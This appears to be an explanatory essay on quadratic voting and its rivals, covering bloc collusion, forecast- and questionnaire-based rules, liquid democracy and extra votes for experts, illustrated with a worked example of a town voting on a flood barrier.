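In *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worried about groups that vote as a block, even if nobody buys other people's votes or breaks a rule. He argued that a united group has more reason than its separate members to turn out and learn which way to vote. Under one person, one vote, this advantage stops growing once everyone turns out and knows which way to vote. Quadratic voting also gives the group more reason to buy votes, and that reason grows with the group's size.

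Suppose an extra vote is worth $2 to each of ten people. On her own, each buys one vote. If they act together, an extra vote is worth $20 to the group, so each member should buy ten, making 100 in all. A group of 100 such people should buy 100 votes each, or 10,000 in all. A group ten times as large has a hundred times as many votes. (This assumes that the pivotal probability stays the same, which it would not if the group became large enough to dominate the result.)

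Hanson later added a correction, that groups also gain by trading votes among themselves, and that this gain keeps growing with group size under both rules. A commenter argued that one person, one vote gives people even more reason to collude than quadratic voting does. The table shows the effect of splitting one person's spending among ten people.

| Rule | One person spending 100 | Ten people spending 10 each | Gain from spreading |
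|---|---|---|---|
| Linear voting | 100 votes | 100 votes | none |
| Quadratic voting | 10 votes | 32 votes | 3.2 times |
| One person, one vote | 1 vote | 10 votes | 10 times |

The commenter is right about buying and trading votes. Someone who controls ten ballots gains the most under one person, one vote and nothing under linear voting. But Hanson's original point still holds for a group whose members agree to cast more votes each. Under one person, one vote, 100 loyal members never have more than 100 votes. Under quadratic voting, they can have at most 1,000 if each has a budget of 100 credits, and 10,000 or more if they can pay with money.

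### Detection, defection and counter-voting

Weyl accepts that a united group buys more votes than its members would separately, but he thinks three things would limit the damage.

Members have a reason to break the agreement. In the group of ten, each member pays $100 for her ten votes. If she secretly buys only one, she saves $99 and gives up nine votes worth a total of $18 to her. Weyl thinks this incentive strongly deters collusion when the population is evenly divided, especially if collusion is illegal and whistle-blowers receive rewards. The deterrent is weaker when a small group is trying to overturn a likely result, because each member's votes become more useful once the others have bought theirs.

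A large conspiracy is also hard to hide. Weyl uses the California vote on same-sex marriage to estimate how large one would need to be. If nobody suspected anything, three to seven of the most extreme voters could do serious harm and could probably escape detection. An agreement that no member wanted to break would need nearly 100 people.

If other voters suspect a conspiracy, they will expect a closer result and buy more votes, which the conspirators then have to outbid. Weyl estimates that it would then take about a thousand conspirators to do much damage.

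These replies work better against secret conspiracies than against open campaigns. Kaplow and Kominers imagine religious leaders telling their followers to spend at least $10 on a candidate, which buys about 3.2 votes. There is nothing to detect, and someone who has followed such a leader for years is unlikely to defect over $10. Larger populations also tend to have more and larger groups of this kind. Kaplow and Kominers think that such groups' power to change how many votes people cast could be the most important effect of adopting the rule. This is speculation, as they acknowledge, because no large electorate has tried the rule.

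It would also be hard to write a law against such groups without discouraging ordinary political association. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which Weyl co-wrote, discusses a related rule for dividing grants among projects. It describes collusion as perhaps that rule's greatest challenge, because measures against collusion may conflict with building communities.

An organised lobby can defeat a lone expert who would have beaten the same people acting separately. Suppose an engineer who inspected a footbridge buys ten votes to close it, for $100. Eight shopkeepers want it open and would each buy one vote on their own, so she would win by ten to eight. If their association persuades each of them to buy two, they win by 16 to ten and pay $32 in total. Under one person, one vote, they would have won by eight to one without organising.

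Weyl's replies don't help the engineer much. The association doesn't need secrecy, and $4 is too little for most shopkeepers to argue about. Counter-voting works when thousands of people can each buy slightly more votes, but she would have to buy all the extra votes herself, and raising her total to 17 would cost $289. She would do better to show her neighbours the inspection report, since seven of them could cast the extra votes for $1 each, though that depends on whether they believe her or the shopkeepers.

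## Voting rules that ask for knowledge separately

Under quadratic voting, the number of votes a person casts reflects both how much she has at stake and how much she knows. Some researchers have designed rules under which voters report the two separately. Others would let people who know little pass their votes to people who know more, or give knowledgeable people extra votes. The example of a town voting on a flood barrier shows how these rules differ.

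### The flood barrier

The barrier will work well if the ground beneath it is sound, but water will seep underneath if the ground is porous. The table shows what each resident would gain or lose compared with having no barrier.

| Group | People | Each, if the ground is sound | Each, if the ground is porous |
|---|---|---|---|
| River residents | 30 | +20 | +5 |
| Hillside residents | 20 | −5 | −5 |
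| Other residents | 49 | +2 | −4 |
| Engineers | 2 | +2 | −4 |
| Whole town | 101 | +602 | −154 |

The river residents want the barrier in either case, because even a leaky one would give them time to carry their furniture upstairs. The hillside residents would lose their view. Everyone else would pay taxes for the barrier and wants it only if it works. Judged by total value, the town should build if the ground is sound but not if it is porous.

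Most residents think the two are equally likely. The two engineers have tested the ground and are 90 percent sure of the answer.

Suppose the engineers think the ground is porous, the town holds a quadratic vote with money, and everyone casts one vote per unit they expect to gain or lose. The river residents cast 375 votes for the barrier. The hillside residents cast 100 against it, the other residents 49 and the engineers about 7, so the barrier wins by 219 votes. If the engineers had thought the ground was sound, they would have cast about 3 votes in favour and the barrier would have won by 229, so the town builds it either way. Rejecting the barrier on porous ground would save the town an expected 78 units, but each of the two engineers would get only 3.4 of those, so neither buys many votes.

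Under one person, one vote, the engineers' view doesn't change the outcome either, but the barrier is rejected instead of built. It loses by 71 to 30 if the engineers think the ground is porous and by 69 to 32 if they think it is sound. Quadratic voting is still the better of the two rules here. If both kinds of ground are equally likely, always building the barrier gains the town 224 units on average, always rejecting it gains nothing, and following the engineers gains 263.

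Quadratic voting would work well if the residents believed the engineers. If the ground were probably porous, the river residents would cast only 195 votes, the engineers and other residents would cast 173 against, and the barrier would lose by 78. If the ground were probably sound, the barrier would win by 526. The engineers could publish a report, but the river residents might suspect them of wanting lower taxes.

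### Forecasts before a quadratic vote

Having the engineers bet on their claims is one way to make those claims more credible. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines such bets with a form of quadratic voting. The procedure has four steps.

1. Participants forecast how each option would affect people outside the group.
2. They buy votes for or against each option at quadratic prices. The organisers add votes on behalf of the outsiders, based on the forecasts.
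3. A random draw picks the option, with better odds for options that have more votes. With two options, a lead of three votes gives a 95 percent chance of winning.
4. When the effects become visible, the organisers settle the bets, rewarding accurate forecasters.

The forecasts can come from a prediction market, where each participant may change the current forecast and earns money if the change makes it more accurate. Suppose the forecast gives a 50 percent chance that the ground is sound, and an engineer lowers it to 10 percent. If the market pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error, she gains $240 if the ground is porous and loses $560 if it is sound. She is 90 percent sure it is porous, so she expects to make $160, even if she has no stake in the barrier.

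When people can both bet and vote, a river resident might bet dishonestly to make the barrier look good. Monroe and Waggoner deter this by making the bets large enough that a big distortion would cost more than anyone could gain from the decision. A forecaster might also vote for whichever option would make her bet pay. To prevent this, the organisers divide each payment by the chosen option's probability of winning. If an option with a 10 percent chance wins, forecasts about it pay ten times as much, so a forecaster's expected reward doesn't depend on the vote.

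Monroe and Waggoner prove that, with two options, even the worst equilibrium achieves at least a fraction 1 − (4/T)^(2/5) of the best possible welfare, less a small amount for distorted forecasts. T is the total value of the best option divided by the largest value any one voter places on an option. Before the deduction for distorted forecasts, the guarantee is about 72 percent when T is 100 and 96 percent when T is 10,000.

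The theorem covers only information about outsiders, such as whether the barrier would push water onto farms downstream. Monroe and Waggoner say that groups could also use the mechanism when information affects the voters' own gains, but they do not settle that case. If the residents believed a forecast that the ground was 90 percent likely to be porous, and voted accordingly, the town would reject the barrier about 90 percent of the time. If the forecast said the ground was 90 percent likely to be sound, the town would build the barrier about 95 percent of the time. The engineers' knowledge would then affect the result, and the river residents' stakes would still count.

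The main practical objection is that nobody learns whether the barrier leaks unless the town builds it, so bets about leaks pay only in that case. If the barrier has a 10 percent chance of being built, the engineer's possible gain becomes $2,400 and her possible loss $5,600, and nine times out of ten she gets nothing. She may also have to wait years for a flood to settle the bet. Few people would want to bet on those terms, however well they knew the ground. The town also has to accept a random draw that sometimes makes it build a barrier it has good reason to reject.

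How the organisers combine the forecasts matters too. In a second version, everyone submits a forecast and the organisers take a simple average. If 99 residents say 50 percent and two engineers say 10 percent, the average is 49 percent, so the engineers barely change the result. Monroe and Waggoner assume that the average is correct when everyone is honest, but that assumption is false in this town. A market does better because one engineer can move the forecast to 10 percent.

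Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, avoid waiting for a flood by paying people to predict the vote itself. They point out that quadratic voting, like majority rule, takes no account of how costly it is for voters to become informed. In the simplest version of their proposal, a randomly chosen committee decides by majority, with one vote per member. Before voting, each member predicts how the others will vote, and she earns more the closer she is. If she expects the others to find out about the ground, she should find out too, because what they learn will determine how they vote. (There is also a tiny chance that one random member's vote decides the matter, which the proof needs.)

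A committee of 15 would include neither engineer 72 percent of the time, but its members would have a reason to read the engineers' report unless each expected nobody else to read it. Camara and colleagues prove that a large committee makes nearly the best choice in favourable equilibria, and in every equilibrium does at least as well as picking whichever option looked better at the start. The payments may have to be extremely large, because the organisers don't know how hard it is to become informed. The simple version also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong, so it gives the river residents no extra weight. The general version doesn't assume this, but it involves buying votes.

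### A questionnaire with two questions

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, need no payments at all. Their rule has voters fill in a short questionnaire, which they illustrate with a university department hiring a colleague. For the barrier, the first question would have four possible answers:

- (a) I want the barrier whatever others know.
- (b) I oppose the barrier whatever others know.
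- (c) What I have learned makes me more inclined to build it than before.
- (d) What I have learned makes me less inclined to build it than before.

Anyone who answers (c) or (d) then predicts what percentage of voters will answer (a) or (c). If more than half the voters answer (a), the town builds, and if more than half answer (b), it doesn't. Otherwise, the town builds if the actual percentage who answer (a) or (c) is higher than the median prediction. To calculate the median, the organisers count everyone who answered (a) as predicting 0 percent and everyone who answered (b) as predicting 100 percent.

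The rule works only if the ordinary residents know something about the ground. Suppose each of the 51 people who want the barrier only if it works, including the engineers, digs a small hole. The holes are dry 80 percent of the time on sound ground and 60 percent of the time on porous ground. Since most holes are dry on both, checking whether dry holes outnumber wet ones would favour building even on porous ground.

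The predictions correct for this. Someone with a dry hole predicts that 66 percent of the town, including the 30 river residents, will answer (a) or (c), and someone with a wet hole predicts 63 percent. The true figure averages 70 percent on sound ground and 60 percent on porous ground, so it tends to be higher than predicted if the town should build and lower if it shouldn't. In a town this small, luck in the digging would still lead to the wrong choice about 6 percent of the time. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that this risk shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

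They also prove that answering honestly is very nearly an equilibrium, even for groups that coordinate. The river residents might want to exaggerate, but the rule already counts their answers as favourable and enters the lowest possible prediction for them, so they can't exaggerate any further.

The questionnaire separates what people want from what they know, but it doesn't give the engineers' better information more weight. Schoenebeck and Tao's main model assumes that everyone's information is equally good. An engineer who has tested the ground properly ticks one box, just like a neighbour who dug one hole. That tick moves the result by one percentage point, while luck in what people find when they dig typically moves it by about three.

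The rule also ignores how strongly voters feel, since it is designed to select what an informed majority would choose. Suppose a leaky barrier were worth 15 units to each river resident instead of 5. Building on porous ground would then gain the town 146 units in total, and the town would build under quadratic voting but still not under the questionnaire.

Everyone also needs to know how many voters are in each camp. Otherwise, river residents can pose as undecided people with dry holes and make porous ground look sound. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no rule that treats all voters' answers alike can fully prevent this kind of deception. People in a small town probably know roughly who lives by the river, but voters in a national referendum would have to guess how large each camp is.

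In *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (2025), Han, Schoenebeck, Tao and a fourth co-author concede that the earlier method is quite sophisticated and that people may not trust it. They replace it with a poll followed by a binding majority vote. In the poll, undecided residents report what they found. Everyone sees the totals, works out what they imply about the ground, and votes. Han and colleagues prove that, in a large electorate, any outcome that no group could gain by changing is very likely to be the informed majority's choice. In simulations with AI models as voters, the two-round vote chose correctly more often than a single vote when the evidence was misleading in this way. Making the second round quadratic would let the river residents' stakes count, but that version would need its own proof.

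### Giving votes to someone who knows more

Delegation lets people who know little give their votes to someone they trust. Liquid democracy, its most flexible form, lets them choose a different delegate for each topic and take their votes back at any time. Delegates can also pass the votes they receive to someone else.

Under one person, one vote, delegation would solve the town's problem. If the 49 other residents give their votes to the engineers, the barrier loses 71 to 30 when the engineers think the ground is porous and wins 81 to 20 when they think it is sound. This works because those residents want the same thing as the engineers. If the river residents gave up their votes too, the engineers would also be deciding whether a leaky barrier is worth having, which they can't determine from their knowledge of soil.

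Abstaining would not work as well. If the 49 stayed home, the river residents would win 30 to 22 even on porous ground. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, observes that abstaining is equivalent to dividing one's vote among those who vote, in proportion to the votes they cast. Here most of each abstainer's vote would go to the river residents.

Strnad mainly considers groups with a common goal, where delegation looks much worse. In one of his examples, 3,000 voters are each right 52.5 percent of the time and have one vote each, while an expert is right 73.1 percent of the time and has ten votes. If they all vote independently, the group is right 99.7 percent of the time. If the 3,000 all delegate to the expert, the group is right only 73.1 percent of the time, because it no longer uses what the other voters know. Delegating would help if all 3,000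 relied on one source, like the hikers who shared a map. It doesn't hurt the 49 residents in the flood town, because they know nothing about the ground.

People may delegate too readily. Strnad describes two experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which participants delegated much more often than they abstained. In the experiment where the researchers could calculate the best rate of delegation, participants delegated at two to three times that rate. Majority voting led to the best decisions, majority voting with abstention came a close second, and delegation was well behind.

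Strnad prefers partial abstention, in which people cast all or part of a vote in proportion to their log-odds weight. An engineer who is right 90 percent of the time would cast a whole vote, and someone who is right 60 percent of the time would cast about 0.18. For independent voters with a common goal, this produces the ideal weights without anyone identifying the experts. But it requires people to know exactly how competent they are, which Strnad calls a very strong assumption and which was not true of the dowser.

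Researchers disagree about whether a few delegates end up with too much power. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports that delegated votes became heavily concentrated in a few "super voters" on the platform LiquidFeedback. It proposes keeping delegations secret until a set time and letting voters rank several delegates. Davide Grossi and Andreas Nitsche defend liquid democracy in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025). According to Interaktive Demokratie's *PERYCLES Presents Liquid Democracy Research in Paris* (2025), they find that influence passed from delegate to delegate shrinks exponentially in practice, and that the problem of all-powerful "gurus" is mostly fiction. Both findings could be true, because a popular delegate can collect many votes directly from voters rather than through long chains of delegates.

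Voters also have to find the right delegates. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) suggests delegating votes on technical proposals to people whose colleagues have vouched for their expertise. This would probably identify the engineers, although people could also vouch for friends who lack the expertise.

*Universally Composable On-Chain Quadratic Voting for Liquid Democracy* describes a blockchain protocol that combines delegation with quadratic voting. Any such protocol must specify whether people delegate their credits or their votes. Suppose everyone in the flood town has 100 credits that expire after the vote, and the 49 other residents all delegate to the same engineer, who opposes the barrier. If they give her their credits, she has 5,000 including her own and can buy about 71 votes. If they each buy ten votes and give her the votes, she casts 500 including her own. River residents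 cast 300 votes for the barrier and hillside residents cast 200 against. The engineer brings the opposition to about 271 votes in the first case, so the town builds on porous ground, and to 700 in the second, so it rejects the barrier. Delegated credits lose most of their force because the quadratic price applies to the pooled credits of 50 people as if they expressed one person's intense preference.

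### Extra votes for passing a test

The most direct alternative is to give knowledgeable people more votes. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought everyone should have a vote, because people without one are likely to have their interests overlooked and to feel insulted, but he didn't think all votes should be equal. He argued that when two people manage something together and disagree, the wiser one's opinion should count for more. In an earlier pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He rejected wealth as a qualification and wanted anyone to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also thought the educated should never have enough votes to pass laws for their own class's benefit.

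The philosopher Jason Brennan revived the idea in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares the electorate to a jury. A defendant could rightly object if the jurors had ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can object for the same reason when ignorant voters impose a government on them. He considers several remedies, including extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

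Mill's numbers would be too small to help the flood town. When the engineers think the ground is sound, their side would still lose 69 to 42 if each engineer had six votes. Each would need 20 votes for their side to win 70 to 69. Under quadratic voting, where the danger is that the town builds on porous ground, each of the engineers' votes would have to count 34 times.

A test would also have to identify people who know about the decision at hand. A general civics quiz wouldn't identify people who understand soil, so the town would need a new test for each decision. Whoever wrote the questions could favour one side. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the federal government stopped them in the 1960s.

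Honest assessors don't need to be very accurate. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example of five experts who are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 percent of the time. The group is right 82 percent of the time with equal votes and 90 percent with ideal weights. An assessor who is right only 60 percent of the time, and who rates the experts by how often they agree with her, still sets weights that make the group right 89.8 percent of the time. Averaging several assessors' scores can reproduce the ideal weights if their errors cancel out. The officials who ran literacy tests, by contrast, had a reason to misjudge people.

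Even an honest test can leave some groups underrepresented. Camara and colleagues cite research suggesting that better-informed voters may not be typical of the electorate. Suppose ten hillside residents pass the town's test along with the engineers, no river residents pass, and everyone who passes gets 20 votes. If the ground is sound, the barrier then loses by 259 to 70, mostly because of the hillside residents, who want to keep their view.

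Brennan replies that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves, so a group with fewer votes need not suffer. That may be true of national elections, but it seems less likely when people vote on a wall at the end of their own gardens. He has also proposed that everyone vote and take a quiz, and that statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had been well informed. Each group would keep its weight. But if no river residents pass the quiz, the statisticians have no data on how informed river residents vote.

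In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund doubts that any such correction could remove every bias that comes with education. He also argues that knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them. On this view, equal votes express citizens' equal standing, and a rule that ranks people by knowledge denies them that standing even if it leads to better decisions. A river resident could accept the engineers' opinion of the soil and still object to their having 20 votes each on whether her house floods, though Mill thought only a fool would be offended by the idea that some people's opinions deserve more weight. A forecast or report gives her less to object to because it leaves her free to decide what to do with the information.
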